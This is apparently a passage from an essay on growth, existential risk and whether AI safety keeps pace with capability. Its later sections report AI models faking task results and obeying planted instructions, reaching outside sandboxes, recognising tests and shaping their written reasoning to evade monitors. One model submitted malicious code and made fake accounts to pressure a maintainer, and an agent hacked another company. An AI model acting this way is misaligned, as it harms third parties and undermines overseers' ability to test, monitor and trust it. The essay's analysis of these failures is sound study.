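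Even where paying for safety helps, a single country counts only its own gain, not everyone's as a planner would. In the earlier example of ten parties sharing a public good, the parties bought 1 unit of safety when acting alone, although 100 would have been best for the group. If they become rich enough to value safety twice as much, they buy 4 units, but the best amount rises to 400. Wealth alone therefore increases the supply, but leaves it at 1 percent of the best amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result, and Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that AI whose values become fixed too early might never respond to the danger.

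### Can money always reduce the risk?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the planner can bring the hazard rate as close to zero as they are willing to pay for, but in Jones's spending model, part of the risk remains however much people spend.

Even a small permanent risk would overturn the survival result. If no amount of spending could push the hazard rate below 0.01 percent a year, catastrophe would eventually be certain for any value of γ, and growth could affect only how soon it happened. At a constant 0.01 percent, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 years but only a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000.

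The assumption that β is greater than α matters for the same reason. In the abstract of his 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner warned that a catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly. The newer paper sets this case aside. If β were no greater than α, only a collapse of consumption to zero could save humanity, so the speed of growth would not affect whether it survived.

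Planning for the cases in which the choice matters is a fair way to choose a policy, but it isn't evidence that those cases are likely. The 65 percent is the chance of survival if safety can keep up, so anyone who doubts that it can would give a lower number. Setting aside the hopeless cases also ignores how long people live before the catastrophe, since a growth policy that can't prevent it might still bring it sooner.

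In more detailed models of AI, extra safety work also reduces the danger without eliminating it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51 percent. A 25 percent chance falls to 14 percent.

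Safety spending could also do harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's estimates, wrote that many people trying to reduce the risk from AI accuse each other of increasing it, and would be very concerned if an institution suddenly spent $100 billion a year on the problem. The commenter hadn't read Jones's paper and asked how much risk reduction it assumed each dollar buys. Jones lets the effectiveness of spending vary widely but never fall below zero, so his model excludes the possibility that spending increases the risk.

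His formula gives a rough idea of how much waste and harm there can be before spending is no longer worthwhile. In his main example, if one dollar in four does as much harm as each of the others does good, spending is half as effective, but the best share of GDP to spend falls only from 15.8 percent to about 13 because the lives at stake are worth so much. If three dollars in eight do harm, spending is a quarter as effective and the best share drops to about 1.5 percent. If half do harm, the best share is zero.

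## When faster technology outruns safety

The arguments for faster growth assume that protection speeds up along with technology. In the first, each level of technology comes with its own protections, however quickly people reach it. In the second, a planner adjusts safety spending as technology advances. If protection instead improves at its own pace, faster technology can make an otherwise unlikely catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example of this.

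### Protection on a fixed schedule

In their example the hazard rate is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of the danger that gets past society's protection. Technology grows as

A = (1 + t)^k,

where t is time in years and a higher k means faster growth. Protection improves on a schedule that does not depend on technology:

x = (1 + t)^(−2).

After nine years, for instance, only a hundredth of the danger gets through. Treaties might work like this if diplomats negotiate no faster when laboratories speed up.

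Cumulative risk is then 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise. With these numbers, humanity has only a 37 percent chance of survival even if technology stands still. Multiplying the hazard rate by 0.05, a figure chosen for illustration, raises the chance of survival to 95 percent when k is 0, 90 percent when k is 0.5 and 61 percent when k is 0.9. The chance is still zero when k is 1 or more.

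Faster progress still shortens the time society spends at each level of technology, but society also reaches each level earlier, when its protection is weaker. If k rises from 0.5 to 0.9, technology reaches level 10 after 12 years instead of 99. Society passes through that level about 14 times as fast, but the hazard rate there is about 60 times as high, so the risk at that level is more than four times as high.

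People living through this might not notice anything wrong. When k is 1.2, the hazard rate falls every year, from 5 percent at the start to about 0.12 percent after a century, but it falls too slowly to prevent a catastrophe, which is still certain eventually. Humanity has a 47 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years at this speed, but only a 5 percent chance if k is 1.5. So the speed of growth can matter a great deal to many generations even when it can't change whether the catastrophe happens.

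### The safety response

A fixed schedule is an extreme case. A small extension, which is an illustration and not part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, covers the cases in which protection speeds up somewhat. Suppose that

x = (1 + t)^(−(2 + ek)),

where e is the safety response, or how much the supply of safety rises when technology advances faster. (In this section e never means the base of natural logarithms.) When e is 0, protection follows the fixed schedule. When e is 1, technology that is twice as advanced at a given date also brings twice as much protection by that date. Cumulative risk is

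0.05 / (1 − (1 − e)k)

as long as (1 − e)k is below 1, and infinite otherwise. The table gives the chance of survival.

| Safety response (e) | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 | k = 1.2 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 91% | 88% | 0% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 97% | 97% | 98% |

Faster growth raises the risk when e is below 1, lowers it when e is above 1, and makes no difference when e is exactly 1. Two people who disagree only about the value of e in this model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about acceleration. When e is 0.5, moderate acceleration lowers the chance of survival only slightly, which might encourage a society to keep accelerating until it had no chance of survival.

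Halving the hazard rate at every date gives a society more protection, but unlike a better response, it doesn't make the rate fall faster over time. If k is 0.9 and e is 0, halving the rate would raise the chance of survival from 61 to 78 percent, as much as lowering k to 0.8 would. But if k is 1.2, the chance of survival would stay at zero because the rate would still fall too slowly.

### Danger from development itself

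Transition risk comes from developing a technology, as when a laboratory first makes an altered virus, whereas the dangers discussed so far come from having one. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post that introduced Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, compared the problem to choosing whether to walk or run through rain. Running through falling rain keeps a person drier because they spend less time in it. If the drops hung still in the air, the person would hit the same number at any speed.

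Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent transition risk by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If development runs twice as fast, the hazard rate is multiplied by 2^ζ, but society spends half as long at each level. Suppose cumulative risk was 0.2 at the original speed, which gives an 82 percent chance of survival. If policy stays the same, doubling the speed has these effects:

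| Exponent on speed (ζ) | Hazard rate at each level | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 87% |
| 1 | 2 times as high | 82% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 75% |

Without a policy response, acceleration lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. A value of 0 means pure state risk, and 1 corresponds to the motionless raindrops. A value above 1 means experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another. That seems plausible where researchers would have used the results of one experiment to make the next one safer, or where the same few inspectors have to watch twice as many laboratories.

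Policy can change this threshold. When development speeds up, each unit of consumption adds more danger, so the planner gives up more of it. Once the planner is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

As before, β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces the hazard rate, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. The threshold is 1 until the planner starts giving up consumption for safety. After that, it is 5 with the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation (β of 2 and γ of 1.5).

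The higher threshold depends on a large policy response. Suppose ζ is 1.5 and the speed of development doubles. The planner cuts consumption by 34 percent, which limits the rise in the hazard rate to 23 percent instead of 183 percent. Society also spends half as long at each level of technology, so the risk it runs there falls by 38 percent. This result requires society to give up a third of its consumption as soon as development speeds up, far more than Americans gave up during Covid-19.

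Protecting against many experiments at once is also unusually cheap in the model. Suppose two risky biological experiments could take place in the same year or in successive years, and a programme that tests wastewater for new diseases costs $10 million a year. Covering both experiments costs $10 million if they happen in the same year and $20 million if they happen a year apart, so speed saves money. But if each laboratory needs $10 million of its own protective equipment, the total is $20 million either way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overemphasises safety measures that can cover many experiments at once, and that in other plausible models policy might not make acceleration safer.

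### State and transition risk together

Stopping technological development would be safest if all danger came from development. But if existing technology is dangerous too, the growth rate with the lowest risk is always above zero, according to a passage from Trammell and Aschenbrenner quoted in 2PM. In that case, a permanent halt wouldn't minimize risk, but this result doesn't establish whether a society should grow faster or slower than it does now.

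Suppose a society has to pass through a dangerous range of technology, and ζ is 2. At v times its present speed, the risk it runs on the way is

S/v + T × v,

where S is the state risk and T the transition risk at the present speed. If S is 0.2 and T is 0.05, the safest choice is to go twice as fast. If S is 0.05 and T is 0.2, the safest choice is to go half as fast. The total at the present speed is 0.25 in both cases, so an estimate of overall risk, however good, would not settle the matter.

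Estimates of the split between state risk and transition risk are little more than guesses. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's post suggested that most of today's hazard rate comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. The commenter estimated that if the present rate were 1 percent a century, halting growth might lower it only to about 0.8 percent, but also noted that most of the risk Ord expects this century comes from later developments. Most of the existing danger could therefore be state risk even if much of the future danger is transition risk.

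### How strongly markets and governments respond

The earlier model of a firm gives some idea of the response to expect from markets. When the first dollar of safety spending halves the harm and later dollars achieve less, the firm's protection grows with the square root of the danger, a response of 0.5. When every dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining harm, protection grows in proportion to the danger, a response of 1. If buyers hardly feel the danger, the firm spends nothing on safety and the response is 0. Making buyers feel more of the harm can get the firm to start spending, but after that, increasing the share they feel raises protection without changing the response.

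The planner responds more strongly because growth also makes people willing to pay more to protect their lives. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, each doubling of technology doubles the danger, and in the long run the planner multiplies protection by 2.3. That is a response of 1.2, slightly above the 1 needed to keep the hazard rate from rising. If real policy had a response of 0.9 under the same conditions, the hazard rate would keep rising for as long as technology advanced.

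The planner buys all safety that is worth its cost to society, whereas markets and governments buy only part of it. This shortfall doesn't necessarily push the response below 1. If real societies always left the hazard rate three times as high as the planner would, the simulation's 65 percent chance of survival would fall to 27 percent, but faster growth would still reduce the risk. Growth becomes dangerous if the shortfall widens as technology advances, for example because more of the new dangers fall on people who are not customers.

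The current shortfall in safety looks large. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Starting from Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk at 17 percent over a century, or 1.85 percent per decade if it stays constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

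According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's appendix, Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over a decade would reduce the 1.85 percent risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. By a rough calculation, that would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation, worth about $1.8 trillion at the $10 million per life that US agencies use, without counting foreigners or future generations. No catastrophe of this size has ever happened, so estimates of both the risk and the effect of the spending rest on judgment. But the programme would pay for itself even if it worked only a quarter as well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (April 2026 revision) likewise concludes that current AI safety efforts are insufficient.

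These estimates show that governments buy too little safety now. They are much weaker evidence of whether governments would close the gap or let it widen if technology advanced faster. But they do suggest that a society could become more careful without waiting for growth. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, raises the possibility of spending a larger share of resources on safety while growth stays the same.

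### Rivalry

Carl Shulman raised a more basic objection to Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft. The draft treats safety policy as a single decision made for the whole world, and Shulman thinks this assumes away nearly all of the problem. A world that made decisions this way would have no nuclear arsenals, because it would never spend anything on nuclear war. After the SARS outbreak, it would have invested enough in disease surveillance and protective equipment to stop Covid-19. Real countries spend money on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and Shulman expects that fear to persist however rich they become.

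A reply in that debate emphasized impatience more than rivalry. If the United States cared about people in other countries as much as its own, it might be willing to pay about ten times as much for global safety. If it gave full weight to future generations, it would be willing to pay far more than that. Shulman answered that concern for the distant future also makes victory more attractive. While the United States was the only nuclear power, some scientists advocated a preventive war because they feared long-lasting totalitarianism.

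Shulman seems right that patience can't replace cooperation. A patient government has more reason to avoid a catastrophe, but also more reason to stop a rival from shaping the future. The reply is still useful because many dangers involve no enemy. Its writer worried more about firms and regulators tolerating mistakes in biotechnology and AI for profit. In those cases, greater concern for the future would simply favour caution.

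Rivalry can also make danger grow faster than it would from technology alone. If each doubling of technology led hostile states to multiply the danger by 2.5 instead of 2, a 2.3-fold increase in protection would no longer keep up. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes risk rising and then falling as wealth grows, but similarly notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall.

When a danger crosses borders, as in the example of the ten parties, each government buys too little safety however rich it becomes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make policy failure sound exceptional when they say it would have to be "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. It seems fairer to ask for evidence of a strong safety response than to assume one until someone proves a failure.

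### Safety work that takes time

Even a society willing to pay for protection may not get it quickly, because some work has to happen in sequence. Suppose protection against a new technology needs five years of experiments, each depending on the one before, plus 50 researcher-years of work that a team can divide. The technology itself needs 100 researcher-years of work, all of it divisible. With ten researchers on each project, both take ten years. With fifty on each, the technology arrives after two years and the protection after six.

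In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's post, a commenter attributed a similar argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. The argument is that faster growth favours unsafe artificial general intelligence, because the work of building it is easier to divide among many people than the work of building a safe one. Another commenter replied that the effort people put into safety matters more than the time available, and that a poor and reckless society might waste the extra years. In the example, protection requires both effort and time. It takes 50 researcher-years of work and at least five years, however many researchers are hired.

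In 2014 Ord examined when work on existential risk does the most good. He argued that work should start early if it has many steps in sequence (which he called serial depth), if it builds skills or attracts more researchers, or if it sets the direction of a field, because a large effort is harder to redirect later. Nearsightedness is a reason to wait. The further off a danger is, the less people know about it and the more likely they are to prepare for the wrong thing. Faster technology makes this conflict worse. It brings the danger into view sooner, but leaves fewer years between when people can see what they need and when they need it.

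Engineers can sometimes shorten the wait, as investigators did when they simulated the Comet's flights in a water tank. But researchers can't easily speed up, in a laboratory, a disease that appears decades after someone breathes in a fibre, and new institutions may also need years to earn trust.

The same delay in protection does more harm when technology advances faster. Suppose protection always takes ten years to catch up. If technology becomes 3 percent more powerful each year, people are using technology about 1.3 times as powerful as their protection was designed for. At 10 percent a year, it is about 2.6 times as powerful.

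*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models the same problem for AI. It covers the 18 months that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's worked example, the chance of catastrophe over that period is 75 percent if development runs at full speed. Gan fits the model to judgments like these, so its results follow from those judgments and are not independent estimates.

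In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI system less dangerous. Raising safety research from 5 percent of a laboratory's computing power to all of it makes this knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast, and halving the hazard still takes 2.9 months. To keep the monthly hazard rate below about 5 percent, the laboratory has to halve the final system's hazard nearly six times. That takes at least 17 months even if all computing power goes to safety research, or 34 months if the research is half as productive as Gan assumes.

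Whether slowing down helps depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. In the scenario, half of the danger comes from operating the current system and half from building the next. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power for development so that it takes a year longer raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous system. Under the same assumption, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance by about 5 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory later moves more quickly through the most dangerous systems. This benefit could disappear if building systems faster made each step more dangerous, as it does when ζ is above 1.

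Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan's formula implies that an extra month at the very start would be worthwhile even if it removed only about 0.2 percent, provided development then continued as before, because the first system is not very dangerous and almost all of the risk still lies ahead. By about month 16, an extra month would have to remove more than 8.3 percent to be worthwhile, because the system in use is already very dangerous and little later hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent.

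## Whether safety has kept pace in AI

Measuring the safety response for AI would require records of both capability and protection. The capability record became much fuller in late 2026, when companies published figures they had long kept private, but the protection record is still patchy. Outsiders can count some of the people and money in safety work and test models for some faults, but they depend mostly on expert judgment to assess the largest dangers.

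### People, papers and money

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated how many full-time staff each had. The total was about 1,100, up from about 400 in 2022, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other work. Even after this growth, OpenAI alone employed more people than the whole field.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, used software to identify AI safety research in the scientific literature. *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) estimates that this research made up about 2 percent of all AI articles.

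Neither count separates safety work the market supplies from safety work it doesn't. Someone who keeps a chatbot polite, which a company would pay for anyway, counts the same as someone who studies how a model might deceive its overseers.

Money is harder to count. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, credits Anthropic alone with deals for $500 billion of computing power. The draft Great American AI Act would provide $300 million for three years of federal AI evaluation, or 0.06 percent of that amount. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the deals may run for much longer than three years and some of the computing power will go to safety research. Anthropic has also given 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, which could narrow the gap if the fund spends much of it on safety.

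Outside scrutiny is growing from a very low base. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, the same access as its employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the agreement but argued that six people can't audit a leading AI company. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

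Companies also publish less about safety than about capability. According to the forum essay *The perilous state of frontier AI*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that leading developers consistently report results for capability tests but omit them for most safety tests. A missing result may mean that a company didn't run the test or that it disliked the result.

### How fast capability has grown

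Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, then score it on text it hasn't seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The pretraining loss is the average over all tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's own code, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

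*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The drop in loss from GPT-4 to the mathematics model would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

The sevenfold figure may not describe a lasting pace. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, much of the rapid progress came from clearing a backlog. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation.

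Loss also doesn't measure what happens after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's losses in reply and described the drawbacks of relying on them. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese summary of the post, gives the figures behind one of these drawbacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

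Measures of what finished models can do suggest a smaller acceleration. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*: by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders can't properly check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive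 and would also show other developers how to go faster.

The cause is open to dispute. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's doubling may be the same one-off gain arriving a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, although one of its four measures shows no acceleration. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's records of their own staff's work, that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice than forecasts based on benchmarks imply.

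A doubling therefore seems a safer summary than a sevenfold rise. But even a doubling halves the time available for protective work that has to be done in sequence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

That could delay safeguards meant to start at a particular level of capability. Anthropic has promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its own development by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Its August risk report said its models had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning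 threshold.

### Faults that customers can see

Customers can notice some faults themselves, such as a chatbot inventing a fact or a coding agent faking a result. The testing firm Artificial Analysis published figures in October and November 2026 on how often models guess when they don't know an answer. Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often models cheat to get a better score and how often they obey hostile instructions planted in their input. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports Gray Swan's results. The table shows a good and a bad score on each test.

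| Fault | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at facts it doesn't know | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 59% |
| Cheats on a task | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| Obeys planted instructions | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50 percent of the questions it couldn't answer and cheated in 4.1 percent of runs. OpenAI's model cheated least but guessed most, and Google makes both the model that guessed least and the one that cheated most. No company does well on both measures, but differences this large between models sold at the same time suggest that developers could fix much of the problem if they gave it priority.

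Buyers have good reason to reward honesty. Suppose a firm gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month, and each faked result costs $20 to put right. At a cheating rate of 0.8 percent the damage is $160 a month, and at 50.9 percent, the rate for xAI's Grok 4.7, it is $10,180. The firm should be willing to pay about $10,000 more for the honest agent. But a faked result looks much like a finished one. If the firm catches only one in ten, the honest agent seems worth only about $1,000 more, and the felt share of harm is 0.1. (Agents probably cheat less in ordinary work than in tests built to tempt them.)

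It is unclear whether buyers pay more for models that are more honest. They also care about ability, price and speed, so sales figures alone wouldn't show this. Finding out would require comparing models that differ in honesty but are otherwise alike, much as economists do with cars.

There is better evidence that buyers can favor less safe products when the danger falls on someone else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a reply quoted by thezvi that the company's filters against biological weapons also block many harmless requests, and that competitors sometimes advertise their permissiveness to biologists. Amodei was defending his company's record, but his account fits the model of the firm, because a biologist bears all the inconvenience of the filter and gets almost none of the protection.

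Some tests show rapid improvement. Anthropic's Siren test gives an agent a routine task inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and leaves something useful just outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that the rule-breaking rate fell from 25.8 percent for Claude Mythos 5 to 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, and to between 0.6 and 1.6 percent for the newest models. Researchers credit extra training in following rules. Recent models still reached or looked outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios, though they rarely misused what they found. That rate fell to about 2 percent or less when their instructions described the sandbox and its rules.

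Anthropic had commercial reasons to do this work. It used Siren to adjust a feature that lets Claude run commands without asking permission at every step, and few customers would turn on that feature for an agent known to stray from its task.

Defences against misuse have also improved. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how the institute's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, though they still found a way past every system they tested.

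### Models that recognise a test

All of these scores depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use, which is becoming harder to believe. METR researchers had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. According to METR's *Notes*, recent models can increasingly tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because something in the environment looks fake.

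In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it does not detect that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it detects half of all tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5 percent. If its successor detects 96 percent of them, they will measure 0.4 percent. The successor will appear more than ten times as safe, although it misbehaves just as often in real use.

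The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment test. Such a thought need not change what a model does, so the distortion of test results may be much smaller. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a closer measure. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic's investigators linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this makes the model look better or worse, or by how much. Kaplan raises the same problem about Anthropic's finding that its larger models get better alignment scores.

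### Dangers that customers don't see

The most serious danger is that a model might secretly pursue aims its developer never intended and do great damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company would very likely have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment of this kind in its models. It cites experience with earlier models, exercises in which researchers deliberately designed harmful training, and Anthropic's own alignment tests. It rates the overall risk as low.

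Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

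If the reviewers are right, most of the present safety comes from the models' weakness rather than from anything people did to supply it. That protection disappears as models improve, so low risk in July 2026 is little evidence of how risky later models will be.

Monitoring would have to fill much of the gap. Companies commonly have one AI agent read another's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting, and stop it before it does harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this possible are weakening. The institute had anticipated the problem in May, when *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change.

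One weakness is that a model's written reasoning may not show what it is doing. Kaplan concedes that stronger models can do more reasoning internally, and that Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes when told to. METR found that after a small amount of extra training, four models could control their written reasoning 8.8 percent of the time, up from 2.9 percent, on tasks unlike those in the training. These rates are low, so the text is still useful evidence. Kaplan thinks that monitors that improve along with the models can keep catching specific violations, such as sandbox escapes.

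Strangers have already been exposed to such offences. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests by AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt did no real harm. The maintainer was not a participant in the test or a customer of Anthropic, and so could not respond by refusing to buy from the company.

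The same month, an OpenAI agent under test hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in response, OpenAI promised in August to slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Here an identifiable victim and public embarrassment drove the safety loop in place of lost sales, but the loop gives no protection against harm that nobody discovers.

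Market pressure is weakest for models a company uses only internally, because there are no customers to lose. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

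Frightened employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from the article how common the fear is. But the people expressing it know the models, and many presumably own shares that would rise in value after a release. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That is a fair point, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

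### A warning about encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. They don't affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

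The companies told the US government about their discoveries before they told the public, and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected algorithms, described their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Both are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

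Most of the benefit goes to people who will never pay either company for it. A warning resembles a best-shot good, because one credible discoverer can alert everyone. The switch is closer to a weakest-link good, because a connection gets the new protection only if the computers at both ends support it. An early warning is valuable because the switch takes a long time. Suppose it takes 18 months and a hostile laboratory would find the same weakness in 12. Defenders who start now would be exposed for six months, instead of 18 if they waited until the attacks began.

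Still, the companies had several interests in acting as they did. They depend on encryption to protect their models and their customers' data, and they would have faced much of the blame if someone had used their systems to break it. They also needed the government's goodwill. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* notes that AI companies were negotiating with Washington that same week over coordinated oversight of AI, and reports that Axios read the statement as an attempt to calm fears. The statement also advertises how powerful the unreleased models are. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, an argument that suits both companies because they do such research.

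The warning is just as useful despite these motives, but they make it a poor guide to how a company would behave if disclosure threatened its main product, for example if it found a flaw it could fix only by withdrawing its best-selling model.

The nearest test of that kind is Anthropic's decision to delay general release of its Mythos-class models from February 2026 to June. It first gave them to selected partners, who used them to strengthen their defences against hacking. Amodei says the delay probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. thezvi accepts that Anthropic's safety measures have involved sacrifices but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to take them.

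### AI as a supplier of safety

If AI can find a flaw in encryption, it might also do much of the work of making AI safe. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI does research that produces more capable AI, which then does better research. In the other, trustworthy AI helps people make new systems safer, measure the risks and restrain development where necessary. People can then safely use more capable AI, which gives them more help.

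Carlsmith hopes people can make good use of a period when AI is capable enough to help a great deal but can't yet overpower people who take sensible precautions. If that works, each advance in capability also brings protection, and the safety response could rise above 1.

By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of routine safety work. It monitored other agents, reviewed transcripts of their behaviour and checked tests for signs that would reveal to a model that it was being tested. This work is valuable, and people could not read so many transcripts themselves, but it consists mostly of finding faults. There is much less evidence that AI has discovered new ways to make a model trustworthy, whereas in capability work OpenAI already reports that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

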